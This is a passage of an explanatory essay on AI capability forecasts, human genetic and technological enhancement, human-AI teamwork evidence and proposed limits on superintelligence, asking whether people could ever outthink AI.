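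Most of the methods depend on METR's assessment or on reports from Anthropic's own staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues reasonably conclude that their model was wrong, but a measurement that would have seemed so unlikely beforehand is also more likely to be too high.

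Forecasters have changed their dates a lot in a short time. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the whole group expected AI to replace the researchers, a harder job, in 2027. Part of the reason is that the methods are new. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had based their original model on METR's time horizons, but in August they admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough.

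Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, used to put superhuman AI in 2031, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Earlier in 2026, Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. That progress is partly independent of METR's evidence, but mathematics is also the field in which computers can most easily check AI's work.

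Erdil, an AI researcher, gave his numbers in a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, after all of this evidence had come out. He thinks there is a real chance that AI research will take off on its own within about two years, but he expects machines to take much longer to do all the work that people do. His median for full automation does not directly contradict the AI Futures Project's forecast, because the project's second event covers only cognitive tasks.

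Large panels tend to give later dates or lower odds, though most of their published answers are older. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of several hundred experts about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. On average, they gave it a 23% chance. They made that estimate before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

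At the end of 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI was in the early 2030s. To qualify, the AI must assemble a model car as well as pass written tests and a two-hour conversation test. Someone who expects AI to surpass every lawyer by 2028 could still give a later date because they expect AI to take longer to master assembling the car.

### Why tasks and occupations got different dates

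In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The dates are far apart even though occupations consist of tasks and both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The way the survey asked the questions probably explains much of the gap. Different respondents got the two questions, so nobody had to make the answers agree. Those asked about occupations first estimated when AI could replace particular workers, including truck drivers and surgeons, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, they would naturally give a later date for all jobs. The word "task" may also bring to mind something short, like translating a paragraph, while "occupation" suggests years of dealing with colleagues and unexpected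 problems.

The researchers' views were not very stable either. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. Opinions that shift by 48 years in one year can't have much basis, so 2116 is poor evidence that human work will last that long. The survey is better evidence that most AI researchers in 2023 didn't expect what happened over the next three years.

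### How past predictions have done

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1985 they still couldn't do most of that work. Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, nearly three decades after their deadline.

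In 2020 Elon Musk expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of 2026, and in 2027 at the latest. The first two predictions failed on any ordinary reading, since in October 2025 the best AI could match professionals on only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The third looks better than the others did at the same stage, but Musk has usually set his deadline a year or two away.

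People who predicted slower progress have recently done badly too. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought AI would take about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. An AI model solved one of these, the Navier-Stokes problem, three years later, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved within a few months.

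Forecasts of AI progress have proved both too fast and too slow. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, but it hadn't. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 was released with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, whereas METR's assessment implies about 1.7.

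The forecasts failed in a rough pattern, with Simon and Musk too early about machines doing everything and the surveyed researchers too late about one difficult thing. Even a few tasks that machines can't do are enough to make a prediction about everything wrong, whereas a single company's success can disprove a prediction that AI can't do a particular task. This is a reason to expect AI to keep surprising people in single fields, and to add some time to any forecast about "virtually all" tasks.

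Amodei's prediction is of the second kind, though its two "almosts" allow for some tasks that machines still don't do better than people. At Davos he mentioned 2027 without committing to it. Anthropic was bolder in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. As of December 2026, that has arguably happened in mathematics but not in most disciplines, and the date Amodei mentioned at Davos has not yet passed.

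The Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can match or beat professionals on freelance projects, gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to improve. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 16% in July 2026, so the odds of success grew more than sevenfold in nine months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, AI would match or beat the professionals on half of the projects by about March 2027 and on 90% by about December 2027. But this trend is based on only two scores, and the remaining projects may be harder for AI than the ones it has already done. Even a score of 90% wouldn't show whether AI was better than almost all professionals or only as good as the ones who had done those projects.

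## Could people catch up, by enhancement or by working with AI?

Even if AI passes people at almost everything within a few years, whether Altman's "never" holds depends on what happens afterwards. People could try to make themselves smarter, or use AI so well that they lose nothing by thinking more slowly. Governments or companies could also stop AI from getting further ahead.

### Choosing among embryos

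Embryo selection is the only form of genetic enhancement for intelligence that companies already sell. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A clinic takes a few cells from each one, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic differences. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score, without any change to its DNA.

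The expected gain in IQ, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

gain = i × s × a.

- i is how far the best of the embryos stands above their average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.54 for ten embryos and 1.16 for five.
- s is the spread of genetic potential among siblings, in IQ points.
- a is the accuracy of the score: its correlation with that genetic potential, where 1 is perfect.

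IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. If genes account for half of that, the genetic variance is 112.5. Siblings share much of their DNA, and *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping with UK Biobank* puts the genetic variance among them at roughly half that of the general population. That is about 56, so the genetic standard deviation among siblings, s, is about 7.5 points. With a perfect score, the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 points.

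This is the figure that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published in 2014, as reported in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). No perfect score exists, though. If a score explains a share p of the variation in IQ, and genes explain half of it, then a is √(p / 0.5). Later estimates differ mainly in p:

| Estimate | Variation in IQ explained | Accuracy | Gain by the formula | Published gain |
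|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 50% (everything genetic) | 1.00 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, upper bound | 33% | 0.81 | 9.4 | 9 |
| Nucleus Genomics, 2026 | 19% | 0.62 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts*, upper bound | 14% | 0.53 | 6.1 | About 6 |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 0.29 | 3.4 | About 3 |

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* bases its bound on the share of IQ variation that common genetic differences could explain. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a lower figure from comparing siblings. Of these papers, only *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) tested a published score on simulated embryos. It combined the genomes of real adults on a computer to simulate ten children per couple, then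 picked the highest scorer.

Nucleus Genomics, an American company, gives a larger figure of 14.3 IQ points in its technical document. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have picked at random gain only half of that, or 7.2 points. Even this smaller figure comes from a model, because nobody has followed children selected this way into adulthood. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog concluded that the company's evidence didn't show it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

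Real parents would gain less than the table suggests. A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos, which cuts the gain found by Karavani and colleagues from 3 points to 2.5. The best embryo may also fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* accounted for such losses, using the scores available in 2016, and estimated an average gain of less than one point. More embryos would help little, since 1,000 would give only about twice the gain of ten.

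The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues calculated that, even with a score that explained 15% of the variation, the chosen child of average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one-in-four chance of being below average. Scores also work less well within families than between strangers, and considerably worse for people without European ancestry, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

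Few people so far have screened embryos for intelligence. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, name two companies that offer such tests, Nucleus and Herasight. They report that one IVF cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars, that the tests add thousands more, and that Britain, Germany and France ban this kind of selection, though with loopholes. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that there isn't enough evidence of the screening's safety and effectiveness for clinics to offer it.

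If every child did gain 7 IQ points, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 145, which could matter a great deal to science. But the strongest version of the claim is about the smartest person alive, who would score only about 7 points higher than before.

### Many generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom saw much more potential in iterated embryo selection, which repeats the process without waiting for anyone to grow up:

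1. Select the embryos with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which might take six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

At 7 points a round, ten rounds would add 70 points in five years. The gain would probably be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation. The scores are also based on data from ordinary people, and nobody knows whether they would work for a combination of genes that no person has ever had.

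Nobody can yet do step 2 reliably with human cells. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first birth from such sperm or eggs in the mid-2030s. If the whole procedure worked in 2035 and ten rounds took until 2040, the first children would reach adulthood in about 2059.

### Editing genes

Gene editing changes DNA instead of choosing among existing embryos. It works in people, at least for single genes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. Doctors now use gene editing to treat sickle cell disease, with edits that patients don't pass on to their children.

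Intelligence is a much harder target, because no single gene has much effect on it. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 10 points would require 50 successful edits in one embryo, and every cut to the DNA risks damaging something else. Researchers would also have to know which genetic differences cause higher intelligence. A score used to select embryos can include a marker that has no effect on intelligence but sits near a gene variant that does, but editing only the marker would not raise intelligence.

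*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* also considers writing a whole genome from scratch, which would avoid the limit on edits. It put the cost at up to a billion dollars and the wait at more than 15 years. No experiment has yet raised a person's intelligence by editing or writing DNA.

### Implants and emulated brains

Unlike genetic methods, a brain–computer interface could help adults. Surgeons have implanted electrodes that let paralysed people move a cursor, type or speak through a computer. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that a woman who had lost her speech could communicate at 62 words per minute this way, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. These devices restore abilities that healthy people already have, and so far none has made a healthy person smarter.

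A faster connection between brain and computer may not help much, because it isn't clear that the connection is what limits people. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimated that people make choices at only about 10 bits per second, roughly the rate at which a very fast typist produces information, though their senses take in vastly more. An implant that gave someone a library's worth of information wouldn't make them think about it any faster. An implant that did some of the thinking itself could avoid this limit, but it would then be an AI.

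Whole brain emulation, a more radical option, would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to record every nerve cell and connection, working out how each one behaves, and running the result as a program. The emulated person would have the advantages of digital systems, such as speed and exact copying.

In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also isn't enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had one for a worm with 302 nerve cells since 1986 and still can't reproduce everything the worm does, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. It would be surprising if anyone emulated a person before the 2040s without a lot of help from AI.

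### A childhood against a release cycle

In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the best score on the Remote Labor Index. By November Anthropic had replaced it twice. A child conceived today with the best available genetic selection would start school in the early 2030s and could begin a research career around 2050. Ege Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters of November 2026, expects full automation by 2040, about a decade earlier.

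A genetic method therefore can't catch up with AI that keeps improving, even if it works much better than anyone now expects. AI could speed up the biological research, but it can't make a child grow up faster. Enhancement could matter for Altman's claim if AI stopped improving for several decades at a level not far above the best people, because people would then have time for several rounds of enhancement, each adding to the last.

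### Who counts as human?

A woman born in 2025 might have her brain scanned in 2085, producing an emulation that thinks a thousand times as fast as she did. If the emulation is still her, a child born in 2025 may one day be smarter than the best AI. If it counts as an AI because it is a program on a computer, the scan has only extended AI's lead. Neither Altman's wording nor biology settles whether the emulation is her or an AI.

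The claim is about people without AI's help, so a workable test for implants is to remove the added part and see what the person can do. Someone with a Claude model in their skull would be back to their own abilities. Someone with edited genes would lose nothing and would clearly count as human.

The test doesn't work for an emulation, because there is nothing to take away. But an emulated person might not stay ahead for long. The brain's design is limited to what could evolve in living cells, while engineers writing AI for the same computers could copy its most useful features and drop the rest. If an emulated person did overtake every AI, "never" would be false in a sense, but people with ordinary brains would still be behind.

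### What happened when people and AI worked together

People can work with AI without surgery or waiting for a new generation. If people and machines have different strengths, a team of both might beat either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

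Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
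| The same, for creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the teams did worse than the stronger partner alone. Teams did better at creative work, such as writing text or making images, than at decisions, and this difference is statistically significant. However, the estimated gain in creative work is based on only 34 results and could be zero. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference.

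The last two rows matter most for the future. Adding a weaker AI to a stronger person improved the result, but adding a person to a stronger AI made it worse. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from experiments with the same design. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the team 69%. When it was to identify birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the team 90%.

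These AIs were mostly narrow systems that predate ChatGPT's successors, so the averages describe older technology. The experiments also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where a team might be most valuable. But the explanation Vaccaro and colleagues propose applies to any kind of AI. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and people who are worse at a task are probably also worse at judging when the AI is wrong.

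### Knowing when to overrule the machine

A little algebra shows how demanding this is. Let the AI be right in a share A of cases. When it's wrong, the person corrects it with probability c. When it's right, the person spoils the answer with probability f. The team is then right in a share

A(1 − f) + (1 − A)c

of cases, which is better than A only if

c / f > A / (1 − A).

With the bird photographs, the AI was wrong about 27 in every 100, and the team's final score means that people corrected at least 17 of those. With the hotel reviews, they spoiled more right answers than they rescued wrong ones. The required ratio rises steeply as AI improves:

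| How often the AI is right | How many times as likely the person must be to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one |
|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

If a doctor checks an AI that is right 99% of the time and wrongly overrules it in one of every hundred cases where it was right, patients would be better off without her corrections, even if she catches half of the AI's errors.

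She could still help by doing a separate part of the job that the AI is bad at, or by telling it something about the patient that isn't in the records. Only three of the experiments divided the work between the partners in advance. Their teams did slightly better than either partner alone, but there were too few results to rule out chance.

### How mixed teams won at chess, and then stopped winning

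Chess players have already tried working with computers. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, promoted a form of the game in which players could consult computers. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters.

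The two men were good at running the programs, comparing their suggestions and looking harder at positions where the programs disagreed, though neither could have judged a grandmaster's position by himself. Knowing when to distrust the programs mattered more than playing well, because chess programs of the time still had weaknesses that a patient operator could find.

As the programs improved, those weaknesses became rarer. In 2017 a program playing alone won an online tournament that also included mixed teams. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly every game is now a draw. A person who overrules Stockfish today is usually making a mistake.

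Teams of people and machines kept an advantage over machines alone for some years after machines had beaten the world champion. Other fields may go through a similar stage, though its length will vary. Mathematics seems to be in it now. Levent Alpöge supplied an idea that Claude needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI's models produced most of the company's October results from a single prompt each. The stage may last longer in work such as running a school, where people disagree about what counts as a good result and no computer can check it.

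### Newer evidence

Software development shows how quickly the value of AI's help can change, and how badly people judge it. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on projects they knew well and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, although the result was compatible with no effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks when they no longer wanted to work without AI.

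Neither experiment tested AI alone. They show whether AI helps people, but not whether people help AI.

The same is true of the most important medical trial so far. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to breast screening either by radiologists with AI support or by pairs of radiologists without it. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the pairs. False alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% rarer in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

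That is 67 more found at screening for every 1,000 cancers. Earlier results from the trial had shown that the AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The AI sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. This is a good argument for using AI in screening. But no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone, so the trial doesn't show that the radiologists were still adding anything. Including such a group would be hard to justify ethically without strong evidence that AI-only reading was safe.

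People can also learn from AI and then perform better without it. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined decades of professional Go games and found that players began to choose better moves after AlphaGo's victories. Many of those moves were new, so the players had not just memorised the machine's. This is the kind of catching up that Altman's claim is about. But Go programs were improving too, and people remain far behind them.

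### The moving target

Genewein and colleagues allowed their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable. Without some such restriction, AI could never get ahead, since a person who can use a superintelligence can match it by asking it to do the task and accepting the answer. If that help counts, Altman's child will never be less capable than the best AI available to them.

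That is true only if the person knows when to accept the AI's answer. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people saw the AI's answer and still did worse than the AI. The argument also requires that everyone can use the best AI, but companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and the best runs can cost thousands of dollars.

Getting an answer is also different from being able to think of it. Someone who hires a good lawyer can win a case without knowing any law. Altman makes this distinction when he says his children will be far more capable than he was but never smarter than AI. The experiments give some support to both claims, since people with AI did much better than people without it but did not become the stronger partner.

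Even a flawless machine would need people to tell it what they find worthwhile. A couple may be worse than AI at every part of planning their wedding, but they are the ones who know whether they want a big party. That gives them a reason to stay in charge, though it doesn't make them smarter than the AI.

### Holding AI back

All of this assumes that AI companies are allowed to build whatever they can. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason (November 2026), in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, objects that the bill would cover systems people already use, and reports that Casar now prioritizes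 a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman made a milder proposal on 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

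An agreement like that needs a measure of how far ahead AI is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, another form of pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could stay within the limit and focus on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at its tasks without improving its predictions of text. No known perplexity score corresponds to the ability of the best human scientist either, so limiting perplexity doesn't yet limit how much smarter than people AI may be.

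OpenAI's limits would let AI stay ahead of people by an agreed amount, so they would not lead to any child being smarter than AI. A ban on superintelligence alone could have the same result, since an AI can be somewhat smarter than every person without being far more capable at virtually everything. Altman's claim would become false only if governments withdrew existing models or held AI at a level that people could eventually reach, perhaps through gains of a few IQ points per generation.

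An American law wouldn't bind China, and any cap would have to last. If AI stayed capped for 60 years and one country then dropped the cap, its machines could pull ahead within months, while the people who had spent those decades catching up would need decades more to respond. But to prove Altman wrong about children born today, a cap would only have to last until one of them overtook the machines.

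Altman's claim to Theo Von that his own son being smarter than AI "will never happen" is therefore partly a prediction about policy, which Altman is unusually able to influence. Sixteen months later, he was asking his competitors to help decide how much smarter than people AI should be.
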